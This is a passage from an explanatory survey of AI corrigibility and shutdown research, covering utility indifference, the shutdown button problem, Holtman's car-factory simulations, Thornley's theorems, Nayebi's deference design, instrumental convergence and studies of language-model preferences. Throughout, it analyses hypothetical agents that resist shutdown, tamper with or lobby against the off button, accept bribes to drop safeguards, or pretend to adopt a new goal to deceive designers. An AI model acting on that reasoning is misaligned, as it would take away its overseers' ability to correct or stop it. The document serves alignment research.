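The paper proposes the Two-Gate rule, under which the agent accepts a change only if it passes two tests. First, the new rules must belong to a fixed set whose VC dimension is capped at a level suited to the amount of data. Second, the new predictor must beat the old one on separate validation data by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest likely error in a validation score and $\tau$ is an extra margin.

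The $2\varepsilon_V$ has the same purpose as the $2\varepsilon$ that protects an optimal action. Validation may overstate the old predictor's error rate by up to $\varepsilon_V$ and understate the new one's by the same amount. If the measured improvement exceeds $2\varepsilon_V$ by at least $\tau$, the true error rate falls by at least $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.02$, an agent that starts with an error rate of 0.30 and can reach 0.10 at best could accept at most ten changes. Unlike the $\varepsilon$-optimiser, it cannot get worse through a long series of small mistakes, as long as the validation scores stay within their stated error.

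That protection lasts only while the tests stay in place. An agent that wants faster gains may have reason to weaken them, so the tests need a safeguard, and that safeguard needs one of its own, and so on. The paper suggests that every change to the tests should come with a certificate that the limit on the VC dimension still holds, but does not claim to have solved this regress. The limit is also hard to compute in practice for a system that changes several parts at once.

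### Why proof may not carry over to a successor

An agent could try to rule out harmful changes by requiring proof, as the Gödel machine does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, describe an obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only if its proof system $T$ proves the action safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one because it doesn't yet know what they will be. It has to argue generally that the successor will act only if $T$ proves the action safe, and that whatever $T$ proves safe is safe.

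The agent must carry out this argument within $T$, so $T$ has to prove that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true", then $T$ can already prove $P$. If $T$ could prove that conditional for every $P$, it would prove every statement, including false ones. The agent therefore cannot approve a successor for relying on $T$, even though the agent itself relies on $T$ whenever it acts.

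The agent can avoid this by giving its successor a weaker proof system that $T$ can prove reliable. That successor must then give its own successor an even weaker one. If the agent starts with a finite stack of such systems, the line of successors ends when the stack runs out.

Another approach uses probability instead of proof. In 2013, Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can consistently describe its own probabilities, including those it gives to statements about those probabilities, if it allows an arbitrarily small error. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) later described a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that, given enough time, learns to treat its later judgements as reliable. An agent could also judge a successor by its measured performance, as Hibbard proposed.

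These approaches let an agent accept a successor that it cannot prove safe, but they allow some error at each handover. Tětek and colleagues' chain of policies shows that even very small errors can add up to a complete loss, so an agent that accepts successors without proof also needs a way to keep errors from accumulating.

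## Agents designed to accept a new utility function

A realistic agent has a reason to resist correction, which is why the rock-collecting agent kept away from its user. Several researchers have tried to design an agent without this incentive. Such an agent would act optimally under its old utility function until someone switched it to a new one, and optimally under the new one afterwards. The *Utility indifference* entry in Arbital, an online reference work, lists three requirements: the agent should not want to prevent the switch, should not want to cause it, and should want to keep the switch working even if it can modify itself.

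Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named the wider goal in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down. It does not deceive them, it repairs or reports broken safety measures, and any agents it builds are also corrigible.

Uncertainty about what to value does not make an agent corrigible. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and trust that they can complain if it behaves badly. The agent will try to learn which drugs satisfy people most, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because the mistake is in its learning rule. Penalties for deception are also unreliable, because an agent that would gain by misleading its programmers has a reason to look for methods that the penalty does not define as deception.

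### Crediting the agent for the switch

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed removing an AI's incentive to block human intervention. He imagined an AI wired to explosives, with a person ready to detonate them if it turned against humanity. An AI planning to do so would first take control of the detonator. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do this, and people could still stop it.

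Five years later, Armstrong applied the idea to changes of utility function. Suppose an agent maximises $u$ until a signal tells it to maximise $v$. From then on, it maximises

$$v \;-\; \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{switch}] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no switch}],$$

where both expectations are the agent's own at the moment of the switch. The last two terms are a credit, equal to what the agent expected under the old function minus what it expects under the new one.

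Suppose the agent expects 8 by the old function if it carries on and 3 by the new function if it switches. The credit is $8-3=5$, so after a switch it expects $3+5=8$. If the probability of a switch is $p$, its expected utility beforehand is

$$p\,(3+5) + (1-p)\times 8 = 8,$$

whatever $p$ is. The table compares this agent with one that switches without a credit and adds up its scores in the same way. Influencing the switch costs nothing here.

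| What the agent does | Chance of a switch | Expected utility without the credit | Expected utility with the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to prevent the switch | 0.1 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Leaves it alone | 0.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Tries to cause it | 0.9 | 3.5 | 8 |

Without the credit, the agent would give up as much as 2 to prevent the switch, but with it the agent would give up nothing. If interfering lowers utility by 0.1 under the old function, the agent expects 7.9 without a switch. The credit then shrinks to 4.9, so the agent also expects 7.9 with a switch, and it does better by leaving the signal alone. If the agent expected 12 instead of 3 under the new function, the credit would be −4, and the agent would have no reason to hurry the switch.

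Once the switch has happened, the credit is a constant, so it does not affect how the agent ranks its actions, and the agent maximises $v$. Before the switch, it maximises $u$ as if its utility function would never change. Armstrong proves both claims for agents that can obtain only a bounded amount of utility. He also proves that, if the agent's choice makes no difference to $u$, it does not care which of several new functions it will receive or how well it will be able to maximise the new one.

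In one sense, this agent never changes its utility function, because a single function scores every history, using $u$ if no switch occurs and $v$ plus the credit if one does. The agent's best plan always included obeying the signal, just as the gardener's best plan included planting whatever her employer asked for.

The agent also needs a definition of what would have happened without a switch. Armstrong sends the signal through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. The agent compares worlds that have the same history up to that random event. Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement, because nothing the agent learns beforehand will change the probability of the outcome. The agent has accurate beliefs about the device, but it acts as if the signal were going to be blocked.

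### What an indifferent agent neglects

Soares and colleagues examine a smaller model in which the agent acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The utility function $U_N$ scores normal operation, and $U_S$ scores shutting down.

They first show that a credit fixed in advance would not work. If the credit stays at 5, a press is always worth 8 to the agent in the example. An agent that wins the lottery and now expects 12 from carrying on will want to prevent the press, and one that now expects only 4 will want to cause it. If the second agent cannot reach the button, it might do something alarming so that the programmers press it.

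The credit must therefore depend on what the agent has done. If its first action is $a_1$, the credit is

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\,a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\,a_1].$$

With this credit, the agent shuts down when the programmers press the button and will not give up anything to change the probability of a press. It also has no reason to ensure that shutting down will work.

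Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt when someone presses the button would take a little extra effort, which would lower $U_N$ by 0.1. If the machines could not halt, $U_S$ would be −97 instead of 3.

| Software | Value if nobody presses | Shutdown score | Credit | Value if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can halt | 8.0 | 3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
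| Machines cannot halt | 8.1 | −97 | 105.1 | 8.1 |

The credit compensates the agent for the disaster, so it saves itself the effort of preparing. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the effort saved and however great the harm. They doubt that this is easy to fix, because the compensation is central to the method. An agent that behaves exactly like a normal maximiser until the button is pressed will make no effort to prepare for that event.

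The formula also gives the agent a reason to press its own button after bad news. Suppose $U_N$ is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected value of $U_N$ given no press is then 10, and the credit raises the agent's utility after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

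Armstrong's random device prevents this trick. After tails, the agent compares being switched with a world where the coin also landed tails but the device blocked the signal, and that world is worth nothing. Soares and colleagues likewise suggest that the problem might be solved by reasoning about what would have happened instead of conditioning on what did happen.

Both versions still make the agent act as if the change will not happen, so it will take bad gambles that succeed only if it keeps its old goal. Armstrong acknowledges that his agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and says that indifference requires this.

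### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, traced part of the problem to the model used by Soares and colleagues. They put the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent never has a reason to protect it. Holtman put the reward function inside the world and used a realistic agent, which foresees what would happen if the function changed.

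Holtman defined the credit as $V_N(x) - V_S(x)$, where $V_N(x)$ is the value that an agent with the normal reward function could obtain from the present state $x$, measured by that function, and $V_S(x)$ is the same for an agent with the shutdown reward function. Suppose the agent could corrupt its shutdown instructions so that after a press it would score only 1 by the original shutdown function instead of 3. An agent with the original instructions could still score 3 from the same state, so the credit would remain 5. The agent would then expect $1+5=6$ after a press instead of $3+5=8$, so it leaves the instructions alone. Holtman proves that the agent has an incentive to preserve its shutdown instructions whenever a press is possible and corrupting them brings no other advantage.

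He also simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. It earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. The public will press a button at the end of step 6, after which each petrol car earns −2. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby the public to press the button earlier or later. Without the credit, it lobbies for delay even when its influence is slight, and when its influence is strong enough, the public never presses the button. With the credit, it builds petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards, and it does not lobby at any level of influence Holtman compares. The simulated agent has perfect knowledge and searches every course of action, so these runs show its incentives but not how a learning system would behave.

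The credit protects the agent's instructions but not its equipment. In another simulation, electric car production will break down at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car at step 3 to prevent it. The agent does not, because the breakdown would lower $V_S$ and so raise the credit, as the machines that could not halt did. Holtman fixes this by adding a large penalty to the normal reward function that applies whenever $V_S$ falls below a set minimum. The agent then prevents the breakdown, and if it builds a second assembly line, it can stop that line. However, it could still build an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown rewards count only whole cars. To prevent this, Holtman relies on the agent's general interest in keeping control of what it builds.

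#### What Holtman proves

Before the press, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises the normal rewards, including the penalty. After the press, it acts exactly like one that maximises the shutdown rewards. The proof has three conditions:

- The agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function untouched.
- The rewards do not depend on which reward function the agent has.
- The rest of the world does not react to which reward function the agent has.

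If the last condition fails, the agent can gain by building a machine that would sabotage electric car production if the agent's reward function were the plain shutdown function. The machine never goes off, because the agent has the combined function, but it lowers $V_S$ and so increases the credit. In Holtman's simulation, the agent then lobbies for an earlier press to collect the credit sooner. Holtman gives a more complex credit that removes this incentive.

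The theorem also does not rule out tampering that happens to increase production. The simulated agent left the button alone when tampering would cut that step's output by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when tampering would raise output by 1%. Designers must therefore ensure that reaching the button reduces the agent's output.

A large enough bribe can also overcome the agent's interest in its own instructions. When Holtman offered an agent free petrol cars to delete its credit, it refused four cars but accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the necessary bribe to about 5,000 cars. But with a very high penalty, anyone who threatened to alter the function could extort cars from the agent, even if the threat was not very credible.

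Holtman says his paper closes the major open points in the problem. It answers the objection that an indifferent agent would let its shutdown instructions decay, but for equipment and other machines, the answer depends on how well the designers can describe a successful shutdown in advance. The agent also still plans as if nobody will press the button. In one run, it spends step 6 improving its petrol line, even though the button is pressed at the end of that step and it never uses the improvement.

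### Learning under interruption

An agent that learns from experience may learn to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked when an agent can learn the best policy for its task even though people keep interrupting it. In their example, a warehouse robot can either sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, someone has to stop the robot and bring it back in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it may learn to stay indoors.

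Suppose sorting earns 6. If the robot goes outside, it earns nothing for that step and 10 for fetching a box on the next. Half the time, a supervisor overrides it and makes it turn back, which earns nothing. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, Q-learning moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

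The best action outside is fetching, worth 10, so the robot learns that going outside is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. When the supervisor makes it turn back, it learns only that turning back earns nothing, so it still prefers going outside.

Standard Sarsa moves its estimate towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ instead, where $a'$ is the action the robot carries out next. Half the time that action is fetching, worth 10, and half the time it is turning back, worth 0. The estimate for going outside therefore averages $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, which is less than 6, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

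Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be optimal without interruptions. This holds if the environment has finitely many states, the agent can fully observe them, and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Interruptions may become almost certain over time, as long as the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. Sarsa has the same property if it updates with the action that its own policy picks.

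Such an agent's estimates leave out interruptions, so it has no incentive to disable the supervisor's controls or to keep them working. The result also requires the supervisor to replace the agent's action. If the robot chooses to fetch a box and someone carries the robot away instead, it will learn that fetching often fails, and Q-learning too will lower its estimate for fetching.

### Thornley's theorems

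In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how widely the difficulty applies. The theorems of Soares and colleagues concern agents that maximise expected utility, while Thornley's require only that an agent's beliefs and preferences meet certain conditions. In Thornley's setup, the agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed or try to cause it to be pressed. In the basic case, the agent's choice affects the probability that the button is pressed, but not what will happen if it is pressed or if it isn't.

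Thornley's First Theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. One condition is that the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on its other options. Another is that it predicts its later choices and takes them into account now, as sophisticated and realistic agents do. Both conditions seem harmless, and an agent that doesn't meet them might be hard to rely on for ordinary tasks.

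Such an agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference about whether the button is pressed. The Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The simplest case is an agent with complete and transitive preferences. Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose it is indifferent between shutting down and making a profit of 8. A useful agent prefers a profit of 9 to one of 8, so by transitivity it also prefers 9 to shutting down. It will therefore try to prevent a press when it expects 9, and by the same reasoning try to cause one when it expects 7. Armstrong's credit avoids this by changing the value of shutting down whenever the agent's prospects change.

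The Third Theorem concerns agents that are patient enough to be useful. These agents will accept losses now to influence a later button press, and more patient agents will accept larger ones. If preventing a press ten steps from now would be worth 2.5 at that time, an agent with discount factor $\gamma = 0.5$ would give up only about 0.002 for it today. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it would give up 0.87, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it would give up 2.26. A designer who makes an agent patient enough to carry out long projects therefore also gives it a stronger motive to interfere with the button.

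Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for designers, who must make sure that an agent violates at least one of the conditions. At first glance, Thornley finds no condition that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and that would clearly help if violated.

One option is to design agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent may lack a preference between two options without being indifferent, so slightly improving one need not make the agent prefer it. Someone who cannot choose between two careers may still be unable to choose after one offers slightly higher pay. Similarly, an agent could prefer a profit of 9 to one of 8 but have no preference between either profit and shutting down. Thornley has proposed this approach in later work.

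### Ranking deference above the task

A recent design makes deference to people the agent's highest priority instead of making the agent indifferent. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, considers an agent that can act immediately, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, listed here from the highest weight to the lowest:

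1. Deference: it scores 1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses utility if its action makes the off switch more or less likely to work than if it had done nothing.
3. Truthfulness: it scores 1 if everything it tells people is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: it loses utility for changing how well a range of other goals could still be achieved.
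5. Task: it earns the ordinary reward for its work, which lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The gaps between the weights must be large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a safety violation. Suppose $B=1$ and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting instead of acting without approval gains $2 \times 10 = 20$ on deference. The most the agent could lose by waiting is 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, or 19 in total. (Nayebi's condition leaves out switch access, which waiting is meant to preserve.)

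Nayebi proves that in a single round, an optimal agent always waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and otherwise does its task as well as it can. Much of this follows directly from the design, which gives the agent its largest reward for waiting. But the objection that an indifferent agent has no reason to maintain its switch does not apply here, because this agent loses utility if the switch stops working. The agent also stays corrigible if it creates other agents, but only because Nayebi assumes that they inherit the same five utilities.

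#### The guarantee over many rounds

The theorem for several rounds allows for errors in the agent's utilities and planning, and bounds the probability that it ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The bound has demanding conditions. Write $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_5$ for the weights. The safety margins in each round must outweigh anything the agent could gain later by violating them, so each margin must be larger than

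$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5\big).$$

The margin for low impact is always less than $\alpha_4$. The sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$, that is, if $\gamma < 1/9$. Such an agent values a reward two steps away at most about 1% as much as an immediate one, so it could hardly carry out a long project.

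The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With $\gamma = 0.1$, ten rounds multiply the error by about 1.1 billion, so the agent's estimates would have to be almost perfect for the bound to be informative. Nayebi also gives a condition under which people are sure to benefit overall, but it requires that the expected task utility never fall below its maximum, $B$, so in effect only a flawless agent can meet it.

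The theorems assume that designers can write down or learn all five utilities, including what counts as a true statement or an irreversible effect. Nayebi says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models and suggests that developers use it as a guide to what they should try to measure. An attacker who rewrites the utilities removes the guarantee. As with self-modifying programs in general, no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will stay corrigible, but Nayebi proves that an auditor can efficiently check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

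## Whether the results predict that AI systems will keep their goals

Designers need special methods for making an agent accept a new utility function only if it would otherwise protect the one it has. Omohundro predicted that capable AI systems of almost any design would do so. Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues supports his prediction for a system that meets four conditions:

1. It foresees how a change to its goal would affect its later actions.
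2. It judges those actions by the goal it has now.
3. It gains nothing from the change in any other way.
4. It chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would.

A system that fails one of these may still keep its goal, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to.

### Foresight and risky changes

Everitt and colleagues assumed perfect foresight, but a real system would have to guess what a modification will do. A reader commenting on Armstrong's post *Closest stable alternative preferences* points out that a change may have high expected utility despite some risk of altering the agent's preferences.

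The chess agent values playing well forever at 6 and playing at random forever at 2. Suppose an upgrade would raise the 6 to 7, but with probability $p$ it would erase the agent's utility function and leave it playing at random. The upgrade is worth $7(1-p) + 2p = 7 - 5p$, which is more than 6 if $p$ is below 0.2. So an agent that judges everything by its present goal will accept a risk of almost 20% of losing that goal. If it made five such upgrades, each with a 10% risk, it would have a 59% chance of keeping its goal.

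For language models, foresight also depends on what the model knows about its own training. In ordinary use, a model does not edit its own weights. Developers change them by training it further. A model could protect its goal only if it knew that training was coming and could affect the outcome, for example by behaving differently during training.

### The timing problem

Omohundro's prediction is part of a wider claim called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals because these help achieve almost any final goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that keeping one's goal should not count as one of these intermediate goals.

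Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence claim is meant to hold for agents with any goal, so it can rely only on means-rationality. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines cake that a friend offers her. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, so she missed no chance to eat it that day, and by the time she declined it on Tuesday, eating cake was no longer her goal. They conclude that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had.

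The results concern what rationality requires and do not predict that AI systems will drop their goals. They are consistent with the fact that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely. They also do not cover a system that keeps its goal only because it cannot change it, since the system would not be keeping the goal as a result of its reasoning.

#### The goal-preserve button

Critics reply that the agent is irrational at the moment it decides to let the goal go. In one version of the objection, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. According to the timing argument, she can leave the button alone without ever being irrational, because she paints on the first day, when she wants the wall blue, and stops on the second,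 when she doesn't. But when she decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and is declining a necessary means to it, just as she would be if she declined to buy enough paint.

Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means it needs, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian throws away her brush, she will later want to paint the wall and be unable to, which won't happen if she instead lets the goal of painting it lapse.

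The critics answer that an agent is irrational if she neglects the means to her goal, whether or not she then fails, because success also depends on luck. On their view, Marian must do what she can see is necessary, and on the first day she can see that she will need both the brush and the goal.

This objection is more convincing for Marian than for Ronya. On the wide-scope view of means-rationality, an agent can be means-rational either by taking the means to her end or by giving up the end. Ronya gives up her end as soon as she decides to, but Marian keeps hers for the rest of the first day while declining to take the means, so she does neither.

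Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he cares that people are not killed, whatever he may come to want. Someone halfway through a crossword may not mind if she loses interest in it by tomorrow. Southan and colleagues define a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, which includes both cases, and they see no reason why every final goal should come with a wish to protect it. Many of their critics think that something an agent would calmly let go is hardly a goal.

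#### The dispute in symbols

Let $u_t$ be the utility function the agent has on day $t$, and $x_t$ what happens on that day. The agent might maximise either of two sums:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t u_1(x_t)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t u_t(x_t)\Big].$$

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent maximises the first sum, and their hedonistic agent maximises the second.

Suppose a finished blue wall is worth 10 to Marian on the second day, and pressing the button on the first day lowers her utility by 1. Pressing is worth 9 by the first sum and not pressing is worth 0, so she presses. Pressing is also worth 9 by the second sum, but the value of not pressing depends on what she will want instead. She should press if she will want a nap that is worth 4 to her by then, but not if the nap will be worth 10. An agent that maximises the second sum has a reason to adopt whatever goal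 is easiest to satisfy, which is the result of Theorem 14.

Southan and colleagues say their argument is not about hedonistic agents, since an agent can abandon a goal without gaining anything by it. Their standard is closer to a count of violations. Let $v_t$ be 1 if the agent omits a required means to one of its goals on day $t$, and 0 otherwise.

| Standard | Marian presses the button | Marian lets the goal lapse |
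|---|---|---|
| Today's function scores every day | 9 | 0 |
| Each day's function scores that day | 9 | Depends on the new goal |
| Violations, according to Southan and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Violations, according to their critics | 0 | 1 |

The two sides disagree only about whether $v_1$ is 0 or 1 when she leaves the button alone. If it is 0, either choice is means-rational, so we can't use means-rationality to predict which one she will make.

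None of this affects Theorem 16, which assumes that the agent uses the first sum. The timing problem challenges the claim that any rational agent must use that sum. If Southan and colleagues are right, the prediction must depend on how developers build and train AI systems. There is a reasonable case that useful systems will at least resemble agents that use the first sum. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to protect its goal. If two actions each make ten paperclips and one of them also changes the agent's goal to baking cakes, the agent is indifferent between them. But a system that can finish a week-long project has to do things on Monday that are valuable only for what they make possible on Friday, and it must judge that value by the goal it has on Monday. This argument is narrower than Omohundro's because it does not cover capable systems that designers might build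 in other ways.

Another philosophical paper, *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions a different step. It argues that the best-known version of the convergence argument, due to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two kinds of account in the literature, one based on probability and the other on fit, can support the dangerous conclusion. Theorem 16 does not need such an account, since a realistic agent only has to compare the expected utilities of its options. The general claim does need one, because it covers agents that may not have expected utilities.

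### When changing a goal serves it

In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong calls the stability of expected-utility maximisers under self-modification "almost a theorem", but he lists several exceptions. Other agents may care about what the agent is like inside, independently of what it does. The agent may be under social pressure to change. Its limited memory or computing power may affect its motives, or it may have trouble trusting its own later judgement. Finally, it may engage in acausal trade, in which agents that never communicate act on predictions of one another.

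In most of these exceptions, a utility function can affect the world other than through the agent's own later actions. Examples include bargaining and Omohundro's case of an agent that adopts a preference for retaliation to deter an attacker.

#### Bargaining with an agent that can read one's goals

Suppose two agents can each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The first agent cares only about its own payoff, so it will defect whatever the second agent does. The second agent can read the first one's utility function and will cooperate only if it sees that the first will too. So both defect, and each gets 1.

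The first agent could rewrite its utility function to add $w$ times the second agent's payoff to its own. If the second agent cooperates, the rewritten agent values cooperating at $3 + 3w$ and defecting at 5, so it cooperates if $w$ is more than 2/3. With $w = 1$, the second agent sees that the first will cooperate, and both cooperate. The first agent then gets 3 instead of 1 by its original utility function, so a realistic agent would make the change.

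An agent that changes its utility function to secure a bargain would not necessarily change it back afterwards. Suppose the second agent has committed itself, and the first now has a chance to restore its old function and defect. Under the old function, defecting is worth 5 and cooperating 3. But the agent now judges by the new function, under which defecting is worth 5 and cooperating 6. It therefore keeps the new function, for the same reason it would once have kept the old one, and may go on caring about the other agent long after the bargain is over. With a more limited change, such as a desire to keep this one promise, it would lose less, as measured by its original goal.

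#### Pressure from designers

Designers can create the same kind of incentive. Suppose an agent can achieve a value of 10 by pursuing its goal freely, but its designers want it to adopt a different goal. If it adopts the new goal, its later actions will still be worth 4 by the original goal. If it only pretends to adopt the new goal, the designers will find out with probability $d$ and switch it off, leaving it with nothing.

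Pretending is worth $10(1-d)$, so the agent accepts the new goal if $d$ is above 0.6 and otherwise hides the old one. Pressure therefore changes what the agent wants only if the designers are good at detecting its goals. If they can observe only its behaviour, the same pressure gives it a reason to deceive them.

### Agents whose preferences are not yet consistent

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent has a utility function. Omohundro expected the threat of exploitation to push inconsistent agents towards having one. Armstrong adds that the strength of this pressure depends on how often they face situations in which they could lose out. It ranges from none for an agent that makes one decision to a lot for an agent that makes trillions of related decisions.

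This pressure can itself change an agent's goals. Omohundro's traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. To become consistent, it has to reverse at least one of these preferences. Any of the three cities could become its favourite, depending on what it reverses, and its present preferences don't determine which it will choose. Armstrong likewise found that an agent that almost maximises a utility function $u$ may turn itself into a true maximiser of some other function.

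An agent could also avoid exploitation without changing its preferences. It could remember its past choices and refuse any trade that would complete a losing cycle, or choose a whole policy at the start and follow it. Armstrong notes that real agents have too little memory and foresight to do either perfectly, and that different limits would lead them towards different preferences.

An agent's goals may therefore change while its preferences are inconsistent, and it may begin to protect those goals only once its preferences are consistent. How close current AI systems are to that point is partly an empirical question.

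### How consistent language models' preferences are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, because a model's answers can vary. They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome $x$ varies randomly around a mean $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. If the mean for $x$ exceeds the mean for $y$ by $d$, and the two variances add up to $s^2$, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is $\Phi(d/s)$, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $d/s$. For example, if the means are 2 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, the predicted probability of choosing the first outcome is 84%.

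Larger models gave more consistent answers. If a model decided each comparison by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the traveller's. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting, more accurately for larger models.

Other tests were closer to what the theorems require. An expected-utility maximiser needs utilities with meaningful sizes as well as an order, because a ranking of three outcomes does not determine whether the middle one is better than an even chance of the other two. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave a gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its outcomes. They also tested models on two-step processes in which one starting state might have a 70% chance of leading to the good outcome and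 another only 20%. Larger models came closer to valuing each starting state by where it was likely to lead, as a V-value does.

These utilities predicted free choices less well. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little more than 60% of the time. There was also evidence against stable plans. When models chose between \$1,000 now and various sums up to five years later, hyperbolic discounting fitted the larger models' choices better than exponential discounting did. An agent that discounts hyperbolically from the present day will abandon some of its own plans, as the voucher holder did. The experiment did not test whether the models would do this, because it did not ask them to choose again as the later date approached.

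#### Preferences and behaviour

More recent work has reproduced the consistency but questioned its importance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used a similar method on seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit it, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. But the paper also reports that these preferences failed to act as incentives for the models' behaviour. Behaviour matters more for goal preservation, since a model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked may do nothing to bring about the ones it prefers.

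A stricter test is whether the sizes of preferences are consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a particular person would pay for things. If that person would pay \$12 for a mug and \$5 for a pen, they should be indifferent between the mug and the pen plus \$7. The models' judgements departed from this kind of consistency, and Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. These judgements were about someone else's preferences, so they do not show that a model's own preferences are inconsistent. But they suggest that a model can handle simple comparisons well and still fail when the amounts have to add up.

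#### Stated resistance to changes of value

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models rate changes to their own preferences. For pairs of outcomes, they described a future in which the model's preference between the two had reversed. They measured the reversal's severity as the difference between the outcomes' utilities, $|U(o_1)-U(o_2)|$. Their "corrigibility score" is the correlation between a reversal's severity and the utility the model assigns to that reversal. A low score means the model assigns lower utility to severe reversals than to mild ones. Scores fell as models grew larger.

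A realistic agent would give the same pattern, because the more it cares about the difference between two outcomes, the more it loses if its later self reverses their ranking. But a model could also produce the pattern by simple association, because a description of a future self that prefers a terrible outcome to a good one sounds bad, and a model that understands text better would notice this more reliably. Mazeika and colleagues say that the result does not indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values.

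### Whether language models keep the goals they are given

Another way to study the question is to give a model a goal and see whether it keeps pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use "goal drift" to mean the tendency to stray from such a goal over time. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini manage a simulated investment portfolio. In the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, they told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no investment served both goals.

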